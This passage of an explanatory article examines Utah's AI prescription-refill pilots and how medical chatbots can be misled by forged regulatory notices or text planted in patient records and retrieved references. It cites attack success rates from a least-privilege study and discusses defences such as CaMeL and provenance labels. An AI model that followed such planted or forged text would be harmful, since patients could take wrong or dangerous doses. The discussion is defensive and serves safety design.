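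| Medical interview | The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests | Agreement |
| Outside databases | Software checks doses and drug interactions against commercial databases | Company statement |
| Dose changes | The AI may not change a dose | Agreement; the company adds that its code makes a change impossible |
| Escalation | Complex, conflicting or worrying cases go to a doctor | Agreement |
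| Physician review | A doctor approves each renewal during the first phase | Agreement and state updates |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a doctor | Agreement |

The outside databases are an important safeguard for the patient on warfarin. The agreement requires an analysis of drug interactions but doesn't specify a database for it. If the model does the analysis from its own knowledge, the forged notice could mislead it. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that the software checks interactions through First Databank, a commercial drug database. That check should flag the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen even if the notice has misled the model, as long as both drugs are on the patient's medication list.

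How well the ban on dose changes works also depends on how Doctronic built it. If the software copies the dose straight from the pharmacy record, the model never writes the dose and can't get it wrong. If the model fills in the dose and a filter checks it afterwards, a wrong dose will get through if the filter misses it. The agreement doesn't specify which design Doctronic uses.

Escalation probably depends partly on code and partly on a model. Code can detect that two records give different doses, but deciding whether a case is clinically complex may require a model's judgement, which a false notice could influence.

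The drug list limits the damage when the other checks fail. It had 192 entries when the parties signed the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, have since been removed. The blood thinner apixaban isn't among the removed drugs.

### Advice that needs no prescription

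These checks control what reaches the pharmacy, but not what the patient reads or does. A patient who sees a false limit of 2,400 milligrams of ibuprofen can take that much from a packet already at home.

Refill patients could have the same problem. Suppose the interview chatbot tells a man that new guidance lets him take two of his blood pressure tablets instead of one. The software sends the pharmacy the correct renewal, but he takes a double dose anyway. The label on the bottle might make him hesitate, but the prescription system wouldn't record a problem until he ran out early.

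In its proposal, Doctronic promises to monitor replies in real time for departures from medical guidelines and to have a language model review every patient interaction. The reviewing model may also have trouble telling whether a notice dated after its training is real.

A service could also limit the model's control over the advice it gives. The model would write a sentence with a blank for the dose, and software would fill the blank from a drug label marked with its date. Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection in a similar way. Alternatively, an output filter could compare every dose in a reply with the label and block any that didn't match.

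Either method should stop a chatbot from presenting a tripled opioid dose as standard, but neither would stop it from telling people that a regulator has suspended COVID-19 vaccines, because that claim contains no dose. A strict filter would also block some correct answers, since doses vary with age, kidney function and the condition being treated.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

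In security engineering, *least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested the idea on software that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has COVID-19. The original design gave a single agent every available tool, while the new one divided the work among several agents and restricted each one's tools and data.

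Kearns attacked both designs using five models, mostly small commercial ones. In some attacks, Kearns planted the text in the free-text fields of a patient's record, and in others, in the reference material that the software retrieves.

| Attack | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in reference material | 31% | 10% |
| Text planted in a patient's record | 42% | 25% |
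| Either route, aimed outside the report task | 21.7% | 2.5% |

The last row covers goals such as disclosing data or misusing tools. The new design nearly eliminated those attacks, and no patient record leaked. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so the extra security didn't make this application less useful.

Attacks on the diagnosis were much harder to stop, and they made up 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded against the new design. The percentages are consistent with 200 attacks on each design, 80 of them aimed at the diagnosis. If those totals are right, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded about 59% of the time against the original design and 40% against the new one. Removing an agent's access to other patients' records doesn't stop it from writing a wrong diagnosis, because its task is to write the diagnosis. Kearns concludes that something independent of the language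 model has to verify clinical outputs.

The planted text in these tests consisted of instructions, and a false fact with no instruction attached could be even harder to stop. The test also covered only one application, and because it changed many features at once, it can't show which restriction helped most.

A stricter design called CaMeL, which Kearns also describes, derives a fixed sequence of steps from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted text. A retrieved document can then supply values but can't add or reorder steps. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and what the system may do with it. On a general test of AI agents, it solved most tasks with provable security, though it was somewhat less useful than an unrestricted agent.

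In a refill service, for example, the drug-ordering step could accept a dose only if it came from the pharmacy record. A dose from the conversation would carry a different label, and the software would reject it even if the model treated it as correct.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem for a medical chatbot because the request may contain a fabricated update. A medical version would need to trust the patient for some purposes, such as choosing which prescription to renew and reporting her symptoms, but not for others, such as setting the maximum dose.

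Labels could also help clinicians who read a chatbot's notes, such as the SOAP note with the tripled OxyContin dose. A safer note would give the origin of each statement:

- *Pharmacy record, with date:* warfarin, current prescription.
- *Patient's report:* headaches for two weeks.
- *Typed in chat, no matching record:* ibuprofen limit of 2,400 milligrams a day.
- *Suggested by the chatbot:* renew ibuprofen.

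Software would have to attach these labels, because a model could label a forged claim as a pharmacy record. The labels would also have to stay attached when someone copies the note into another system. Even then, a label shows only where a statement came from, and doctors can't judge accuracy by source alone because pharmacy records can be wrong and patients are often right.

In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI. This is only a partial safeguard, because the label covers the whole prescription and wouldn't show a pharmacist that one fact behind it came from a pasted notice.

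### A route for genuine updates

A service that keeps user claims away from doses needs another way to learn about real changes. Suppose the FDA approves a new label for a menopause treatment. A safe update could work like this:

1. **Named source.** The service keeps a fixed list of the bodies it accepts for each kind of fact. For US drug labels, that is the FDA.
2. **Authentication.** The software fetches the label directly from the official source or checks a digital signature on the file. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents can still be mistaken.
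3. **Clinical approval.** A doctor or pharmacist decides which products and patients the change affects. The FDA's hormone therapy announcement, for instance, didn't affect every product in the same way.
4. **Dated version.** The service saves the new label with its source, effective date and approver, and keeps the old one.
5. **Tests before release.** Staff try the update on a separate copy of the system. Some test questions should get new answers and others should get the same answers as before.
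6. **Rollback.** If the update turns out to be wrong, staff restore the previous version and use the dates to find the patients who may have seen the error.

The approved label goes into the document store, and the software adds it to the context when it is relevant to a question. The model's weights stay the same, so staff can reverse the update by replacing a document.

Text from a chat should never enter the update process for the chatbot's document store, even as a draft for a clinician to approve. Anyone can type a fake notice into a chat, and a busy reviewer will eventually approve a convincing one. Once in the document store, it could mislead every patient who asks about the drug it names.

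A user's message can still trigger a check. If someone pastes in a notice about ibuprofen, the software can take the drug's name, look up the current label and ignore the rest of the notice. The chatbot would then receive any genuine change from the FDA's record, which would not include a forged one.

Doctronic has parts of such a route. Its agreement requires separate testing and live systems, and checks for tampering with software or information. Co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told MedCity News that the company's physicians write the guidelines its models use. The proposal includes regular guideline updates but doesn't specify who approves each one or how to reverse it. It also mentions using clinical outcomes in AI training. The company would need to keep unverified chat claims out of that data, or a forged notice could eventually affect the model's weights.

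### When FDA rules apply

Federal law requires companies seeking marketing authorisation for internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends authentication, integrity checks, event logs and a way to recover from an attack.

Under the other policy, a company can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan could cover a new model version or a defined method for adding clinical information. A notice typed by a user couldn't meet its terms, because nobody would have specified or tested the change in advance.

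These requirements apply only if the software is a medical device, which depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Software that only gives general health information may fall outside the definition. The law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, but that exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A chatbot that decides whether a particular person should get a drug is therefore much closer to being a device than one that explains what a headache is.

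The FDA's position on the Utah systems is unsettled. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the company has entered the FDA's jurisdiction. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

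Utah can't settle the matter itself, because its agreements waive only state rules. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same questions about a newer Utah pilot: whether the software is a device, whether it needs FDA review, and whether an AI can lawfully prescribe at all.

### What physician review can catch

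A doctor who checks each renewal could catch errors the software misses. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough independent checking.

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. A physician's blog post, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review and warns against treating agreement as proof of safety.

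The sample was small and the data came from the company's own physicians, but their initial disagreement rate of 9% suggests that they weren't approving everything automatically.

If those rates held for 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. Doctors would object to about 65 of them at first and about 22 after a second look. In the first phase, a doctor decides each of these cases before the pharmacy gets an order. In the second, a doctor reviews the order after it goes out. In the third, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so they would probably see one or two of the 22. The errors may be mild, though. The Utah Department of Commerce reported in its status update that none of the disagreements up to then rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

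Sampling is also a slow way to find a rare error. If a bad guideline affects $k$ renewals in a month and doctors review a random share $s$ of all renewals, the chance that they see at least one affected case is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If ten renewals are affected, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. The doctor reviewing it still has to notice the error.

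A high agreement rate can also hide automation bias. Suppose an AI makes ten wrong recommendations in 100. Careful reviewers who catch eight of them agree with the AI 92% of the time, while deferential reviewers who catch two agree 98% of the time. If the state required 95% agreement before reducing supervision, the AI would pass only with the deferential reviewers.

Utah uses a threshold of this kind for some newer pilots, though it also requires that the AI miss none of the rules that should stop a prescription. Counting how many planted errors the doctors catch would measure their vigilance directly. The planted errors should include fabricated regulatory updates, because ordinary refill requests reveal little about how doctors handle a false fact in an otherwise tidy note.

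### The pilots since April 2026

The strongest objection to Utah's arrangements came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Perrone dates the letter to March and reports the members' concern about automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interactions.

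The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when renewals would go out before any physician saw them.

The board has since gained more influence. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals. The State of Utah's presentation to the board also lists stricter requirements for continuity of care.

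Doctors were still reviewing every refill when Perrone wrote in July, and the state has tightened the conditions for ending that phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to leave the first phase. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, as well as the AI office's approval. The change is sensible because 250 successful statin renewals are weak evidence of how the AI handles blood thinners. The agreement's initial term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond it requires a new decision by the office.

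Utah has also approved other companies. Its agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but no controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that three more pilots approved in October could eventually operate without human review. August AI will handle refills, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will issue initial prescriptions for acne. Only Nolla had started by 8 October.

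Nolla's narrow scope offsets much of the risk of a first prescription, which might seem riskier than a refill because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Its AI uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved creams and other treatments for the skin. Fixed rules exclude children, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

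A forged notice that an acne cream is now safe in pregnancy shouldn't change the outcome of such a rule, because the code doesn't use the model's judgment about whether the cream is safe. The rule still depends on accurate information about the patient, so a patient who wrongly answers that she isn't pregnant might get the cream.

Accounts of Nolla's review stages differ. The state's description covers this type of pilot in general, so Nolla's own terms may not match it exactly.

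| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's account of Nolla | State's general description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, with daily reviews afterwards | Weekly reviews afterwards, once agreement reaches 95% over hundreds of cases |
| 3 | Weekly reviews of a sample | Monthly reviews of at least 10% |

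Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. For pilots like this one, the state requires companies to report severe adverse events and critical failures within 24 hours, which pauses automated prescribing and restores full physician review. Nolla also says independent firms stress-test the guardrails. A published test using fabricated medical updates would be especially useful.

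### The case for easier refills

Supporters argue that the old system also harms people. Up to half of patients with heart disease or diabetes don't keep to their medication plan, MedCity News reports. Oskowitz attributes about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to missed medication. Many patients miss doses because of cost, which a refill chatbot won't solve unless it makes care cheaper. But he argues that delays and paperwork account for a significant share of missed doses.

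Utah's shortage of primary care doctors gives it a reason to try chatbot prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites reporting that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage in at least part of the county, and some counties have no primary care doctors. Someone who runs out of apixaban while waiting for an appointment risks a stroke. For that patient, a chatbot that renews the right drug immediately could be safer than a three-week wait for a careful doctor.

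Price could matter too. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

These benefits are plausible but not yet well measured. In its spring update on Doctronic, the state cited anecdotal reports of round-the-clock availability, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. It also acknowledged that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most of those measurements were scheduled for later phases. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but only about three months had been covered, and doctors were checking every request during that time.

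The possible benefits affect how strict the safeguards should be. A system that sends every slightly unusual case to a doctor stops more bad renewals but also delays more good ones. Copying the dose from the pharmacy record avoids much of that trade-off because it blocks a forged dose without slowing an ordinary refill.

### Who is liable

Utah's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlawful conduct when the company's AI renews prescriptions under the terms of their agreement. Injured patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, including lawsuits.

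The agreement also protects doctors whose names appear on renewals but who don't deal directly with the patient. The division won't enforce several professional conduct rules against them for relying on the AI. According to the state's FAQ page, a licensed physician remains responsible for every prescription and professional standards still apply. A patient could therefore sue over a renewal even though the state had agreed not to discipline the named doctor for it.

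It isn't clear who would lose such a case. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor and member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI is equally responsible. Few such claims have reached them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the state now requires companies in its pilots to insure themselves against AI-related harm or set aside their own money to cover it. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but she still has to show that someone was at fault.

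A patient who fabricated the update herself would have a weak claim against the company, since she knew it was false. Someone who pasted in another person's forgery in good faith would have a stronger one, especially if the company knew the chatbot was vulnerable to forged updates and hadn't fixed it. The forger might also be liable, if anyone could identify them.

Because the agreement doesn't cover Doctronic's free chatbot, the state hasn't promised to hold back enforcement if the chatbot's advice breaks the law.
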